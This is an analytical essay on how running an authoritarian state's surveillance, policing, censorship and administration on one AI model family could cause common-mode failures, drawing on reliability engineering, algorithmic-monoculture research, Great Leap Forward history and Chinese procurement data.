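# Correlated failure when one AI model family runs a regime's surveillance, policing and censorship

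## What the coercive apparatus is, and what running it on one model family would mean

The coercive apparatus of a state is the set of bodies it uses to watch, censor, police and punish people, along with their supporting administration. In an authoritarian state it also keeps the rulers in office, so a technical breakdown can have political consequences. Over the past few years, China has been adding AI to this apparatus, as have Russia, Iran and others to a lesser degree. Many writers on the subject worry that AI could make such regimes permanent, but it could also make them more vulnerable. If surveillance, policing, censorship and administration all come to depend on one AI model or a few closely related ones, a single flaw, faulty update or interruption could disable them together. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, meaning that several components fail because of one shared cause.

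In a correlated failure, the regime would lose coercive capacity, a term with more than one meaning. *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* (Bernard, 2026) summarises a study by the policy researchers Jeba Sania, Marta Ziosi and Fazl Barez, who define it as the extent to which the executive monopolises force and other means of compulsion. For questions about breakdown, it is more useful to define it narrowly as how much the apparatus can find, stop and punish in a given week. The six systems in that study, including a face-recognition payment system in the Moscow metro and a welfare-fraud detector in Amsterdam, are separate products from six countries, so a fault in one has no obvious way to spread to another. Large general-purpose models could change that, because one model can do many jobs.

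### The four functions and what AI does in them

Surveillance means finding out where people are and what they are doing. The AI used for this is mostly computer vision, software that picks out faces, vehicles and crowds in camera footage. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) points out that computer vision was in wide commercial use before the current boom in language models. One of its examples is Zhangjiang, a town in Shanghai's Pudong district, which in 2023 ordered software to monitor gatherings in real time and raise alarms. The alarms can go up to the district's "City Brain", a command platform that by 2021 reportedly drew on at least 290,000 cameras.

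Policing, which here includes the work of prosecutors, courts and prisons, uses AI to connect cases, predict trouble, draft documents and recommend sentences. Police in Hubei province pool hotline complaints, incident reports and case files in a system that uses a language model to look for hidden risks, according to *China*, an overview of AI in criminal justice from the Blavatnik School of Government. Ryan and colleagues found that a prosecutor in Shanghai who wants to drop a case against a model's recommendation has to give reasons and complete an approval form.

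Censorship is largely the work of private companies, which Chinese law makes responsible for what their users post. Software makes the first pass. A product from the Chinese technology company Baidu gives each upload a probability of breaking the rules, and thresholds determine whether the upload is blocked, slowed or queued for a person. How many people remain in this work is disputed. The Insider's *AI in an iron grip* describes a China that no longer needs large numbers of moderators, whereas Ryan and colleagues reviewed more than 100 job postings for content censors and found employers still looking for political judgement. (Job postings show that firms are hiring, not how many people they employ, so both accounts may be partly right.)

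Administration is the routine work that connects the rest of the apparatus: taking calls, sorting complaints, assigning tasks and writing replies. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), issued jointly with the state planning commission, list thirteen uses for government departments. One is to automatically classify, rank and dispatch incoming documents, calls and work orders. The two agencies also limit the models to a "supportive" role, which formally leaves decisions with officials.

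### Models, weights and families

A modern AI model is a very long calculation. It takes in text or an image as numbers, combines them with a huge set of other numbers, called weights, and produces a result, such as the probability that a post breaks a rule or the next word of a police report. Software sets the weights during training by running the model on vast quantities of examples, measuring how wrong the results are, and adjusting each weight in the direction that reduces the error. When training ends, the weights are a file. If that file is copied to a thousand servers, all thousand copies have the same flaws. The wording of an answer may vary from one run to the next, but the gaps in what the model learned remain.

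A foundation model is a large model that a developer trains on broad data and others adapt to many tasks. The main way to adapt one is fine-tuning, a second, much shorter round of training on specialised material such as case files. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's existing weights, so police and court versions of the same base model keep much of what it learned, including mistakes that the new material doesn't correct. The Cyberspace Administration of China recommends this kind of extra training for specialised work such as law enforcement.

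An office can also leave the weights unchanged and attach its own documents, so that the model receives the relevant passages with each question. The Shanghai Public Security Bureau's *公安人口管理信息应用（2026年升级改造）用户需求书*, a statement of requirements for upgrading its population-management software in 2026, takes this approach, with each police branch building its own knowledge base and querying it through a base model. Officers might think of the result as their branch's own AI, even though the next branch could be using the same model. One reason the bureau gives for the design is that it can switch quickly if the technology changes, which is evidence against the idea that a police force would be permanently locked into one model.

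A model family is a group of models that come from the same base model or from the same developer's training process. Baidu's Ernie family powers both its automatic censorship product and the tool it sells for human reviewers. Models in a family can differ in size and weights but still have learned from much the same data. A monoculture is an arrangement in which many offices or decisions rely on one model or on closely related ones.

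### One complaint, four offices

Suppose a shopkeeper called Lin writes online that the district government demolished her shop and never compensated her. She adds a photograph of eleven neighbours outside the district office and says they will be back on Friday.

The platform sends the text and the photograph to a moderation service. The model returns a probability of 0.6 that the post incites a gathering. The platform blocks anything above 0.9 and publishes anything below 0.3, so it holds this post for a human reviewer, who sees the model's label before reading Lin's text.

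Lin has also phoned the city hotline, where a model transcribes the call, files it as a repeat complaint about compensation, gives it a priority and sends it to the housing bureau with a draft reply.

On Friday a camera alarm reports a crowd outside the district office. Ordinary vision software counts the people. A language model then combines the alarm with recent posts and hotline calls and writes a two-line explanation for the duty officer at the command centre.

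Finally, the local police station's system collects the post, the work order and the camera note into a profile of Lin, grades the risk she poses and suggests a home visit. The officer gets one page, written by a model.

Chinese institutions have proposed most parts of such an apparatus. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes a patent from a law university in Chongqing for a system that scores petitioners, people who seek redress for wrongs done by officials or others. Sensors and cameras in the rooms where petitioners meet officials would detect heightened emotion. The system would also rate as high-risk anyone who had posted inflammatory comments more than three times in a month, gone over a year without steady work, or reportedly stayed indoors for a week. The patent is only a proposal, and it is unclear whether police will fully deploy such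 systems.

Lin's complaint passes through four offices with separate budgets, but if all four use copies or fine-tuned versions of one base model, much the same weights process it each time. Suppose she referred to Friday's gathering by a new slang phrase that the base model takes to mean a sale. The post goes up, the hotline call gets a low priority, the duty officer is told that shoppers are queuing outside, and the police profile comes back green. This is a blind spot, a class of cases that a model consistently fails to detect. A false positive is an innocent case wrongly flagged. If all four offices mark a harmless complaint as a threat, their agreement looks like corroboration. An outage is a period in which the system gives no usable answer, rather than a wrong one. The offices would notice an outage within minutes, but they might not notice the blind spot until the crowd had arrived.

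The head-counting software, though, would keep working through all of this. Ryan and colleagues found that the justice systems they examined all combine different forms of AI, including computer vision, voice recognition and language models. So for the foreseeable future, "running on one model family" would probably mean using one family to interpret, rank and summarise information, on top of a lot of older software. The boundary between the two is moving, since newer models handle images as well as text, and Ernie already does both in Baidu's censorship products.

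### How close any state has come

No state is publicly known to run its whole coercive apparatus on one model family. China is the best-documented case. Cheung and Lau (2025) judged in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* that most police applications of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were still pilots, and that officers mainly used them for basic tasks such as drafting documents. Their source for the drafting claim is a 2024 book, which predates the wave of police announcements about DeepSeek in early 2025, so the evidence for that claim is weaker than it seems. Ryan and colleagues independently described generative AI in the city platforms as at a relatively early stage. They also warned that officials and vendors both gain by exaggerating what their systems can do.

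Reports from 2026 describe more ambitious plans for AI in policing, and perhaps more actual use. In August, *AI-empowered safety* (2026), published in the state magazine *Beijing Review*, presented AI as deeply embedded in public security and a main driver of the country's growing safety. The magazine has an interest in promoting that view. *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (Zhang, 2026) reported in June on an equipment fair in Beijing where firms showed cameras that they said could measure a suspect's vital signs and even core motivation. *基于大模型的公安智能预警系统研究与应用* (张 and 蔡, 2026) proposed an early-warning system that would use a large model to combine many kinds of police data. One author works for Huawei and the other for Guangdong's provincial police, so the idea has some institutional weight, but the paper describes only a method.

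In the most recent assessment, *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, published by the research organisation RAND on 30 November, Jake Rinaldi and Mei (2026) conclude that Xi Jinping has centralised political authority over internal security without unifying the fragmented bureaucracy beneath him. They see AI as a workaround for that fragmentation, but one that may create new vulnerabilities. Offices that buy separately will tend to end up with different models, which would reduce the risk of common-mode failure, but a platform shared by all of them to get around the fragmentation would increase it, because they would all depend on the same component.

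Russia is further behind. The Insider reports that only about 7% of the country's 15 million cameras were connected to AI in May 2026, and that a contractor for the FSB, the security service, failed to deliver a system for monitoring the media and forecasting protests.

### The argument in five premises

The case for expecting a shared and politically serious failure needs all of the following.

1. The apparatus is coming to rest on few models.
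2. Using different models would not fully separate their failures.
3. A shared failure would disable real coercive capacity.
4. Regimes cannot or will not pay for enough redundancy, meaning spare capacity that can take over or check the work when the main system fails.
5. The interruption could last long enough for opponents to act.

Arguments with this many steps are weaker than they seem. Someone who gives each of the five premises an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole chain about a 33% chance (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

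The first premise is only that the models are few, so the argument needs the second premise to cover regimes that use more than one family. Chinese policy encourages sharing, and under the 2025 guidelines county governments should in principle use the models of the government above them. But the guidelines name no particular model, and the patents that China Media Project collected variously mention DeepSeek, Ernie, iFlytek's Spark, Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT. If models from different developers fail on different cases and at different times, the argument holds only for a regime that runs everything on a single family.

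The third premise is the most open to doubt. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) consider a system that is 99% accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It catches nearly all of the ten and wrongly flags about 10,000 others, so roughly one alert in a thousand is right. A police force would lose little by going without such a list for a week. Anastasopoulos and Lian grant that AI is good at identifying people already on file, filtering predictable content and sorting leads for human review, and a failure in those tasks would hurt the regime. Even so, it would have other means of coercion. They note that Iran's government survived the uprising of January 2026 by using live ammunition and militias, after its cameras had failed to keep millions of people off the streets.

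The Chinese guidelines warn departments against duplicate construction and wasted resources, which discourages keeping spare systems. But they also suggest manual review and cross-checking between several models for services that deal with the public, and they call for emergency plans. How much backup a regime needs depends on the type of failure. Clerks and officers who have been kept on can cover for a model that has stopped, but they can't correct for a model's blind spot unless they suspect it exists.

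The fifth premise depends both on how long the outage lasts and on whether opponents know the system is down. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that much of AI's power over a population comes from people's belief that they might be watched at any moment. An outage that nobody outside the police hears about leaves that belief intact, however long it lasts.

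## Common failure and scattered failure: how a shared model differs from a human bureaucracy

In a large human bureaucracy, something is always going wrong somewhere, but when a clerk loses a file, an officer takes a bribe or a pipe bursts in one district office, the other offices carry on. Offices that all depend on one model may instead fail together. How much this differs from a human bureaucracy depends on what the offices share and whether human offices are as independent as these examples suggest.

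Engineers have worked on failures with a shared cause since the 1970s, mostly for nuclear power stations. The IEC, the standards body that publishes the electrical engineering vocabulary Electropedia, calls these common cause failures and notes that the potential for them makes redundancy less effective. Its narrower term, defined in the entry *common mode failure* (2014), also requires the components to fail in the same manner. Engineers have never agreed on one definition, according to Rausand and Lundteigen's university lecture slides, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. For copies of one model, the two terms nearly coincide, since identical copies tend to fail in the same manner.

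The 1980 definition of common-mode failure that Rausand and Lundteigen consider most comprehensive excludes cascades, in which one failure causes the next. A cascade occurs if the hotline wrongly labels Lin's complaint and the label misleads the police. The failure is common-mode if the hotline's software and the police software each misread her slang phrase on their own because they run the same model.

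### Five things offices can share

Rausand and Lundteigen split a shared cause into two parts. The root cause is whatever goes wrong, and the coupling factor is the property that exposes several components to it, such as shared software, maintenance staff or physical location. Five coupling factors matter most for offices that run AI, and each spreads different failures.

| What the offices share | What spreads through it | What does not |
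|---|---|---|
| Weights | Blind spots, biases, trick inputs that fool the model | Power cuts and network faults, if each copy has its own servers |
| Update channel | Faulty releases, wrong settings, bad lists of banned terms | Faults in a release that an office hasn't installed |
| Hosting | Power cuts, network faults, overload, login failures | Blind spots, if the hosted models differ |
| Data | Gaps in the training examples, false or missing records in a common database | Power cuts at one office |
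| Supplier | Installation mistakes, loss of technical support, a corrupt engineer | A sudden stop, if the copies run without the supplier's help |

Suppose the four offices that handled Lin's complaint each keep a copy of the same model in their own server room. A power cut at the hotline stops only the hotline, but the slang phrase fools all four copies. If the offices instead run four unrelated models in one data centre, a power cut there stops all four, but the phrase might fool only one. The term "separate systems" could describe either arrangement.

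An update channel delivers changes to an office. It can carry login certificates and lists of banned terms as well as new model weights, so a faulty update can disable offices whose models have nothing in common. An office that stops taking updates avoids the next faulty release but keeps its existing blind spots.

Shared data can cause two separate problems. Models trained on the same examples may have the same gaps, and offices that look people up in the same register will all act on a false entry in it, however good their models are.

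A shared supplier takes longer to cause failures than the other items on the list. If a developer went bankrupt tomorrow, copies already on police servers would keep running, though there might be nobody able to repair them. But offices that buy from the same supplier usually end up sharing several of the other items too.

Listing shared traits can reveal possible common failures, but it can also exaggerate them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission groups components by similarities such as manufacturer, maintenance and environment, and treats each group as having a high potential to fail together. It has also warned that uncertainties in its modelling may lead it to overestimate that potential. Working out how much sharing matters requires some arithmetic.

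### The arithmetic of thirty offices

If there are *n* offices and each is down on a given day with probability *p*, the average number down is *np*, whether or not the offices share causes of failure. Shared causes change how widely the number varies around that average.

Each office on its own contributes a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). Each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs of offices then adds *r* times that amount, where *r* is the correlation between two offices' failures: 0 if they are unrelated, 1 if the two always fail together. The total is

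variance = *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*].

If 30 offices are each down on 1% of days, an average of 0.3 offices are down per day. If they fail independently, the variance is about 0.3, and the chance that ten or more are down on the same day is about 2.5 in 10 trillion. If all 30 depend on one system, the average is still 0.3, but the variance is 30 times as large. All the offices are then down together on 1% of days, or three or four days a year, and working the rest of the time.

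The shared system and the thirty independent offices have the same average downtime. But the shared system has fewer days with any trouble, because at least one of the thirty offices is down on 26% of days. A government that switches to the shared system can therefore make its apparatus look more dependable in monthly statistics while creating the possibility of losing all of it at once.

Most real arrangements lie between these extremes, where the variance can mislead because it doesn't show how the bad days are distributed. The beta-factor model, which the engineer K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975, makes shared failures explicit. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures come from a common cause that always takes down every component. If β is 10%, each of the thirty offices is still down on 1% of days, but on a tenth of those days all thirty are down together. That is 0.1%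 of all days, or about one day every three years.

For failures this rare, *r* is almost equal to β, so the variance formula gives about 1.2 instead of 0.3. With that modest-looking increase, a total stoppage goes from something that would never happen in the life of the universe to something most interior ministers would experience. Partial dependence on one system is enough to create the problem.

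Spare copies help less than people expect for the same reason. Suppose a system fails silently at a rate λ, and engineers find the fault only when they test it, at intervals of τ. With two identical copies, of which only one has to work, Rausand and Lundteigen give the fraction of time that neither works as approximately

[(1 − β)λτ]²/3 + βλτ/2.

The left-hand term covers the two copies failing separately, and the right-hand term covers the common cause. If λτ is 0.02, a single copy is unavailable 1% of the time. With β at 10%, adding the second copy cuts this to 0.11%, about nine tenths of which comes from the common cause. Three copies that decide by majority have the same common-cause term.

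A checklist in the IEC's safety standard for electronic control systems puts β between 0.5% and 5% for the computing part and between 1% and 10% for sensors and the devices that carry out the system's commands. An older checklist, from 1987, goes up to 30% for the worst designs. Both rely heavily on expert judgement. *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) explains that β is hard to measure directly because common failures are rare. Nuclear countries have pooled their records since the 1990s to get around this. An interior ministry with one national platform and a few years of experience has far less data for estimating β.

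Those figures also describe physical equipment, so applying them to language models would be a mistake. β is close to 1 for a blind spot in identical weights, because if one copy can't recognise a phrase, none can. It is close to 0 for power cuts at separately hosted copies. A single β for the whole AI system would average failures that affect every copy with failures that usually affect only one.

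### What research on algorithmic monoculture adds

The comparison so far has assumed that the shared system is, on average, at least as reliable as the separate ones. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) proves that sharing an algorithm can make decisions worse even when nothing breaks.

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or buy a more accurate ranking from an algorithm, which gives every buyer the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, each taking the best remaining candidate on its list. If both use the algorithm, the second firm has to take the algorithm's second choice. Its own evaluator would have ranked the candidates independently and might have found a good one whom the algorithm had ranked too low.

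Kleinberg and Raghavan show that this loss can outweigh the algorithm's greater accuracy under two conditions. The first is that when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, either ranking's top choice is better on average than its runner-up. The second is that a firm choosing later does better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking. When both hold, for any level of human accuracy there is an algorithm more accurate than the humans that each firm will rationally adopt, even though the two firms together would have hired better people without it.

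The theorem transfers to policing fairly directly. The firms become two police units that each have one surveillance team, and the candidates become suspects of varying danger. If both units rank suspects with the same model, they work down the same list, and neither pays attention to someone the model ranks too low. But the effect occurs only when the algorithm is only somewhat better than the officers, since a much better one makes up for the lost independence. The effect can also be small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, with three candidates, the quality of hires falls by about 4%, and in another, with three firms, each firm's result falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Depending on the assumptions about how rankings go wrong, sharing a model can also make no difference or be an advantage.

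Later research on algorithmic monoculture has not settled how large the losses can get. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives an upper limit on them in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare, but it leaves the question open for other models of monoculture. Sharing a model may therefore do a regime little harm day to day, which makes the arrangement easier to adopt. The danger is concentrated in cases where every office is wrong about the same person.

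*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures how often every decision-maker fails the same individual, and divides it by how often that would happen if the failures were independent. A ratio of 1 means the failures overlap no more than they would by chance. Suppose each of four offices misses 5% of real threats. All four would miss one threat in 160,000 if their errors were independent, but one in 20 if they shared every error, which gives a ratio of 8,000.

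In one set of experiments, Bommasani and colleagues trained models to predict several things about the same people, such as whether they had a job or health insurance. Some groups of models learned from the same records and others from separate samples of the same population. Models that shared records generally failed more of the same people, though not every time. The error rates were almost identical either way, so testing each model separately would not have revealed the overlap.

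The results for sharing a foundation model were less clear. The researchers had models judge whether celebrities in photographs were wearing earrings or a necklace. They expected the most overlap among models built on CLIP, a foundation model for images, but found more among models they trained from scratch on the celebrity photographs alone. They suspect that CLIP's much broader training kept the models built on it from picking up oddities of that one collection.

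The overlap in errors also depended on how developers adapted the shared model. For both images and text, it was greater when they froze the model's weights and trained only a small add-on than when they fine-tuned the model. This is relevant to the Shanghai police design, in which branches attach their own documents to an unchanged base model. If the pattern holds for today's far larger models, which is uncertain, branches that fine-tuned their copies would share fewer errors than branches that didn't. But a lightly fine-tuned version that kept 99.92% of the original parameters produced about as much overlap as a fully fine-tuned one, so the percentage of shared weights is a poor predictor of shared errors.

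An obvious remedy is to train several models instead of one, and Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) work out when that helps in *Monoculture Robust Learning*. Some errors come from chance in training, such as the random numbers the process starts from. Retraining on the same data with new random numbers can produce models that fail on different cases. Other errors come from the data. If the data include no examples of some rare group, every model trained on them may fail on that group.

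A kind of protest that makes up one in 10,000 police reports has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 10,000. Reducing that chance to 1% takes a sample of about 46,000. A kind of protest that has never happened before will be absent from a sample of any size. Buying models from different developers may not solve this either, because language models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes, as Kim, Garg and colleagues found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025).

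### When officials fail together

The argument that a human bureaucracy is safer assumes that its members fail separately, which is often false under a dictatorship. Officials in different provinces who have never met still answer to the same superior and fear the same punishment, and either can be as strong a coupling factor as shared software.

The worst case was China's Great Leap Forward. In 1958 Mao Zedong launched a campaign to industrialise rapidly and moved peasants into communes. Local officials competed to please him by exaggerating their harvests. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*, a preliminary draft by Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016), reports that a commune in Henan province claimed a record wheat yield on 8 June. By 5 September the claimed record for rice had reached an absurd level of about 450 tonnes per hectare.

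All 22 provinces for which Fan and colleagues have figures overstated their 1958 grain output. Jilin exaggerated least, by 13.4%, while Shandong exaggerated by 307.8%. Because the provinces all erred in the same direction, their errors accumulated in the combined total. If their mistakes had been independent, some provinces would have reported too little, which would have cancelled much of the error.

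The leadership knew that officials exaggerated. The vice premier in charge of agriculture allowed for this, estimated the national harvest at 425 million tons, and guaranteed at least 375 million, but the real figure was about 200 million. In 1959 output fell by 15%, yet the state took more grain from the countryside than the year before and exported a record amount. Fan and colleagues estimate that about four million people died that year and ten million the next.

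*China's Great Leap* (An, Li and Yang, 2001) attributes the disaster to a systemic failure of central planning, which put excessive demands on every province at once. Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, found evidence that careers mattered too. Among officials just above and just below the line between full and alternate membership of the party's Central Committee, status affected how much grain they took from the peasants. In engineers' terms, the campaign was the root cause, and the system of promotion and punishment was the coupling factor. The government had also closed the private grain markets and filled the newspapers with propaganda, so it had no independent source to check the reports against.

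It is harder to establish how much Mao knew. Fan and colleagues infer it from what each level of government did. The centre decided how much grain left each province, and the amounts showed no sign of relief for the worst-hit provinces until 1961. Provincial officials decided how much to sell back to the villages, and they were already sending more to the hungriest areas in 1959, so they knew which areas those were. But the transfers would have followed the same pattern if Mao had known and not cared. Fan and colleagues rule that out chiefly because peasants were the party's base, and their reasons are weaker than their data. The inflated harvest reports are evidence of correlated failure whether or not Mao knew.

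Officials can also fail together by refusing orders. Suppose thirty police units face a crowd. One will refuse to fire whatever the others do, another will refuse once one unit has, another once two have, and so on up to the last, which waits for the other twenty-nine. All thirty refuse. But if the unit that was waiting for one refusal waits for two instead, only one unit refuses and the other twenty-nine obey. In a model like this, the units' failures become correlated only when they can see one another failing, so a government can learn almost nothing from years of quiet service about how they would behave in a crisis, as several communist governments in eastern Europe discovered in 1989.

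### What a shared model changes

Thousands of human officials can also fail together, and the variance formula applies to them as much as to servers. Rulers have kept parallel security agencies partly because they feared such a common failure. But shared models still differ from shared incentives in important ways.

Identical models make errors that match more closely than those of human officials. China's provinces all exaggerated their figures, but by anything from 13% to 308%, so comparing neighbouring provinces gave a clue that something was wrong. Thirty copies of one model with the same input and settings give essentially the same wrong answer, so comparing their answers doesn't reveal the error. This similarity also helps an opponent. Bribing one official doesn't influence the official in the next district, but wording that gets a post past one copy of a censorship model will probably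 get it past the rest.

A shared model can also fail everywhere sooner than a human bureaucracy. The competition in harvest claims took a summer to reach its height, and a mutiny spreads only as fast as soldiers learn of it. A model's blind spot is in every copy from the first day, and a faulty update can reach every connected office in minutes without anyone having to be persuaded. But a bad update can also be easier for the regime to reverse than a mutiny, because engineers who identify the fault can often restore the previous version quickly, while there is no equivalent way to restore the loyalty of soldiers who have changed sides.

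Local discretion is probably the most important difference. In the famine, the people who sent false figures upward often knew the true ones. Fan and colleagues recount that the director of the National Bureau of Statistics advised provincial statisticians to report whatever pleased their leaders but to keep the real numbers in case Beijing asked for them later. When Liu Shaoqi, the second-ranking leader, spent two months in his home province in 1961, he could find out what had happened. When a model misses a case because of a blind spot, it leaves no accurate record to recover. The case can be found only if someone saw it independently, and fewer people will have done so if officers only read the model's summaries.

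How much of this discretion survives depends on what officials still do. Officers who know their district and can overrule the model will each correct some of its errors in their own way, which makes failures less correlated across offices, while officers who must justify every departure from its advice will mostly follow it. A ruler may still prefer officers who follow the model, because the discretion that lets an officer catch its mistakes also lets him refuse to fire on a crowd. Automating the officer's judgement makes mutiny less likely but a shared technical failure more likely, and a ruler who fears his police more than a software fault could reasonably accept that risk.

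## Who supplies China's police and censors

China is the easiest place to test the premise that surveillance, policing and censorship are coming to depend on a few AI models, because Chinese law requires government agencies to publish their tenders. The records usually show the buyer, the seller and the price, but often not which AI model the product contains. Most of the available figures therefore count companies, although one company can sell several models and many companies can sell the same one.

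The Herfindahl index measures market concentration as the chance that two purchases picked at random came from the same supplier. It equals the sum of the squares of the suppliers' market shares. The index is 10% for ten equal suppliers and at least 25% when one company has half the sales, however small its rivals are.

### Who does the buying

Almost every level of government buys surveillance technology. Haver, in *The Role of US Technology in China's Public Security System*, found purchases by the Ministry of Public Security, the bodies under it, provincial departments and city bureaus. In June 2026 the criminal investigation detachment of one district branch of the Hangzhou police also invited bids for its own big-data platform, according to BidsFactory's *Public Tender Announcement for the Big Data Collaborative Security Platform Project* (2026). ChinaFile reviewed some 76,000 central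 and local purchase notices from 2004 to mid-May 2020 for *State of Surveillance* (2020) and judged the resulting systems to be partly coordinated at best.

There seems to be no published breakdown of police spending by level of government. The nearest recent substitute is *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026), a study by the Washington research group C4ADS. According to *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026), the study draws on 346,298 procurement records from Tibet, Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. C4ADS searched the records for 165 Chinese terms, such as "facial recognition", and flagged contracts containing at least two.

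In Xinjiang this left 368 contracts, and *The Paper Trail of Repression* (Introvigne, 2026) lists the main buyers and sellers. Police bureaus were the listed buyer in 55, or 15%, so in Xinjiang, at least, other bodies signed most of the flagged contracts, although Kondi calls police bureaus the primary buyers of surveillance equipment. The leading supplier, Xinjiang Zhixiang Technology, had 14 contracts, China Mobile's Xinjiang branch had 10, and CCS Public Information Industry had seven. If each contract had one supplier, there were at least 50 suppliers, and two contracts picked at random would have the same supplier at most about 2% of the time.

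That extremely fragmented market is mostly for installing and connecting equipment. Xinjiang's police have also used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which pools data from across the region to identify supposed security threats. The regional police bureau developed it, according to Bernard. A bad installer can leave a few towns with faulty cameras, while a fault in the platform could affect police all over Xinjiang. This difference can't be seen from the number of contracts.

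### Cameras and video platforms

Camera projects often go to companies that don't make the cameras. Kondi found that the projects rely largely on domestic distributors, especially the three biggest telecom companies, while Hikvision and Uniview remain major manufacturers. *Digital Surveillance in Tibet* (Namgyal 2026) describes a similar division of labour. In Tibet, China Mobile and China Telecom build and maintain the networks behind the police's cameras and command platforms, and private engineering firms do much of the installation.

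Hikvision is the largest manufacturer. Hikvision (2026) reported revenue of 92.5 billion yuan for 2025, nearly three times its rival Dahua's 2024 revenue. By a rough estimate, Hikvision has about 55% of the Chinese market. Omdia's *The global video surveillance market shows divergent growth amid technological transformation* puts the world market at $25.9 billion in 2024, of which $16.8 billion was outside China, leaving about $9.1 billion in China. *以利润为经营核心，创新业务占比提升* (2025), a stockbroker's note on Hikvision's results, puts revenue from its main domestic business at 17.8 billion yuan for the first half of 2025, or roughly $5 billion a year.

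The true share is probably lower, because Hikvision's revenue includes products other than video surveillance, such as door-entry systems. If the share were 40%, two purchases picked at random would both be from Hikvision 16% of the time, and at 55% this would rise to 30%. Both shares include buyers other than the police. Hikvision's public-service unit, which sells to the police, brought in only 13% of the company's revenue in that half-year, although some sales through distributors may appear elsewhere in the accounts.

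Its rivals also do a lot of police business. In 2020, Uniview claimed on social media to have won 741 projects under Safe City and 249 under Sharp Eyes, two government surveillance programmes, according to IPVM's *Uniview PRC China Investigation*. A project could cover anything from a village to a large city, so these numbers can't be converted into a market share. Smaller firms such as Tiandy and Lianxin were at the Beijing police fair in June 2026 that Zhang covered.

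Local governments that buy separately can still end up with identical software. The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* (2023) describes an 85-page contract from Chengmai, a county on the southern island of Hainan, far from Xinjiang. According to a specialist at IPVM, a surveillance research firm, the Hikvision product that the county bought included Uyghur detection in its "Standard Configuration". If features like this come as standard, counties that have no contact with each other will get the same recognition model, along with its blind spots.

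In the Financial Times article *China overhauls world's biggest surveillance network with advanced AI*, Olcott (2026) reviewed 12 local tenders for the current round of upgrades and found budgets from just under 1 million to about 10 million yuan per district. Yaodu, a town in Sichuan, set aside 900,000 yuan for 175 cameras with software to detect abnormal behaviour. Analysts put the cost of the first generation of equipment, from the mid-2010s, at 300 billion yuan, so the upgrades add to the old network rather than replace it. Some authorities are keeping their cameras and replacing only the local servers that collect the footage.

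More of the analysis now happens on those servers or in the cameras themselves. This reduces shared hosting, so a power cut in a central data centre is less likely to stop the analysis everywhere. But thousands of cameras may hold copies of the same weights, so the upgrades don't reduce shared blind spots.

Tight budgets could also weaken the biggest manufacturers' hold on the market. China's video surveillance market shrank by 2% in 2025, its fourth straight year of decline, according to *Global video surveillance market grows 4.3% to $27 billion*, which summarises later figures from Omdia. The leading manufacturers have started putting profit ahead of market share and turning down low-margin projects. Hikvision announced in 2024 that it was leaving five contracts in Xinjiang, and one of Olcott's sources blamed payment problems. A poor county that still wants cameras may have to buy them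 from a smaller manufacturer.

### Recognition, speech and data analysis

The best recent figures for AI software market share in China come from *中国AI软件市场半年度追踪,2025H2*, a half-yearly tracker by the research firm IDC. The first three rows below cover software run on customers' own servers, which cautious government buyers usually prefer. The last column is calculated from IDC's shares and gives a range where the sizes of the smaller suppliers are unknown.

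| Market in 2025 | Leading suppliers | Chance that two purchases share a supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | SenseTime 19.5%, Hikvision 16.7%, AInnovation 9.3%, China Telecom's AI company 7.5%, Dahua 7.1% | 9–11% |
| Speech and language | iFlytek 15.6%, Baidu 14.2%, Alibaba 10.4%, Tencent 8.9% | 6–11% |
| Platforms for building models | 4Paradigm 30.4%, Huawei 25.0%, Transwarp 2.5% | 16–17% |
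| Language models rented through public clouds | Volcano Engine, part of TikTok's owner ByteDance, over 40% | At least 16% |

These shares include sales to banks, factories and shops as well as to the police. AInnovation, for example, mainly sells systems that look for defects on production lines, so the police market for vision software is probably more concentrated than the table suggests. Megvii, Yitu and CloudWalk, which used to rank with SenseTime as China's leading face-recognition companies, are not among IDC's top five, but they have looked for police customers. In 2019 the American company Dell advertised a laptop for Chinese police, developed with Yitu, that offered "all-race recognition", as AP reported.

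What each vision supplier sells may matter more in future than how many suppliers there are. Under the older approach, a supplier trained a separate model for each job, such as reading number plates or spotting fires. IDC describes a shift to single large vision models that do many jobs. A police force with ten of SenseTime's older models has ten sets of weights, which can fail on different cases. If it replaces them with one large SenseTime model, market shares don't change, but a single flaw can affect all ten jobs.

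In speech recognition, iFlytek has the largest share but is far from dominant. Smaller companies hold 50.9% of the market, and many of them are regional integrators, which assemble other firms' products into a working system. IDC describes speech and language software as standard equipment for government hotlines, so this software would transcribe and sort complaints like the shopkeeper's.

Meiya Pico works in a narrower field, extracting data from phones and computers that the police have seized. It has supplied police in Lhasa, Tibet's capital, with remote intrusion techniques and has trained foreign forces, according to Tibet Watch's *A Long Shadow*. Its share of the police market isn't public. Even if it supplied every force in China, a failure in its tools would delay work on seized devices but leave cameras and censorship running.

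### Network filtering and private platforms

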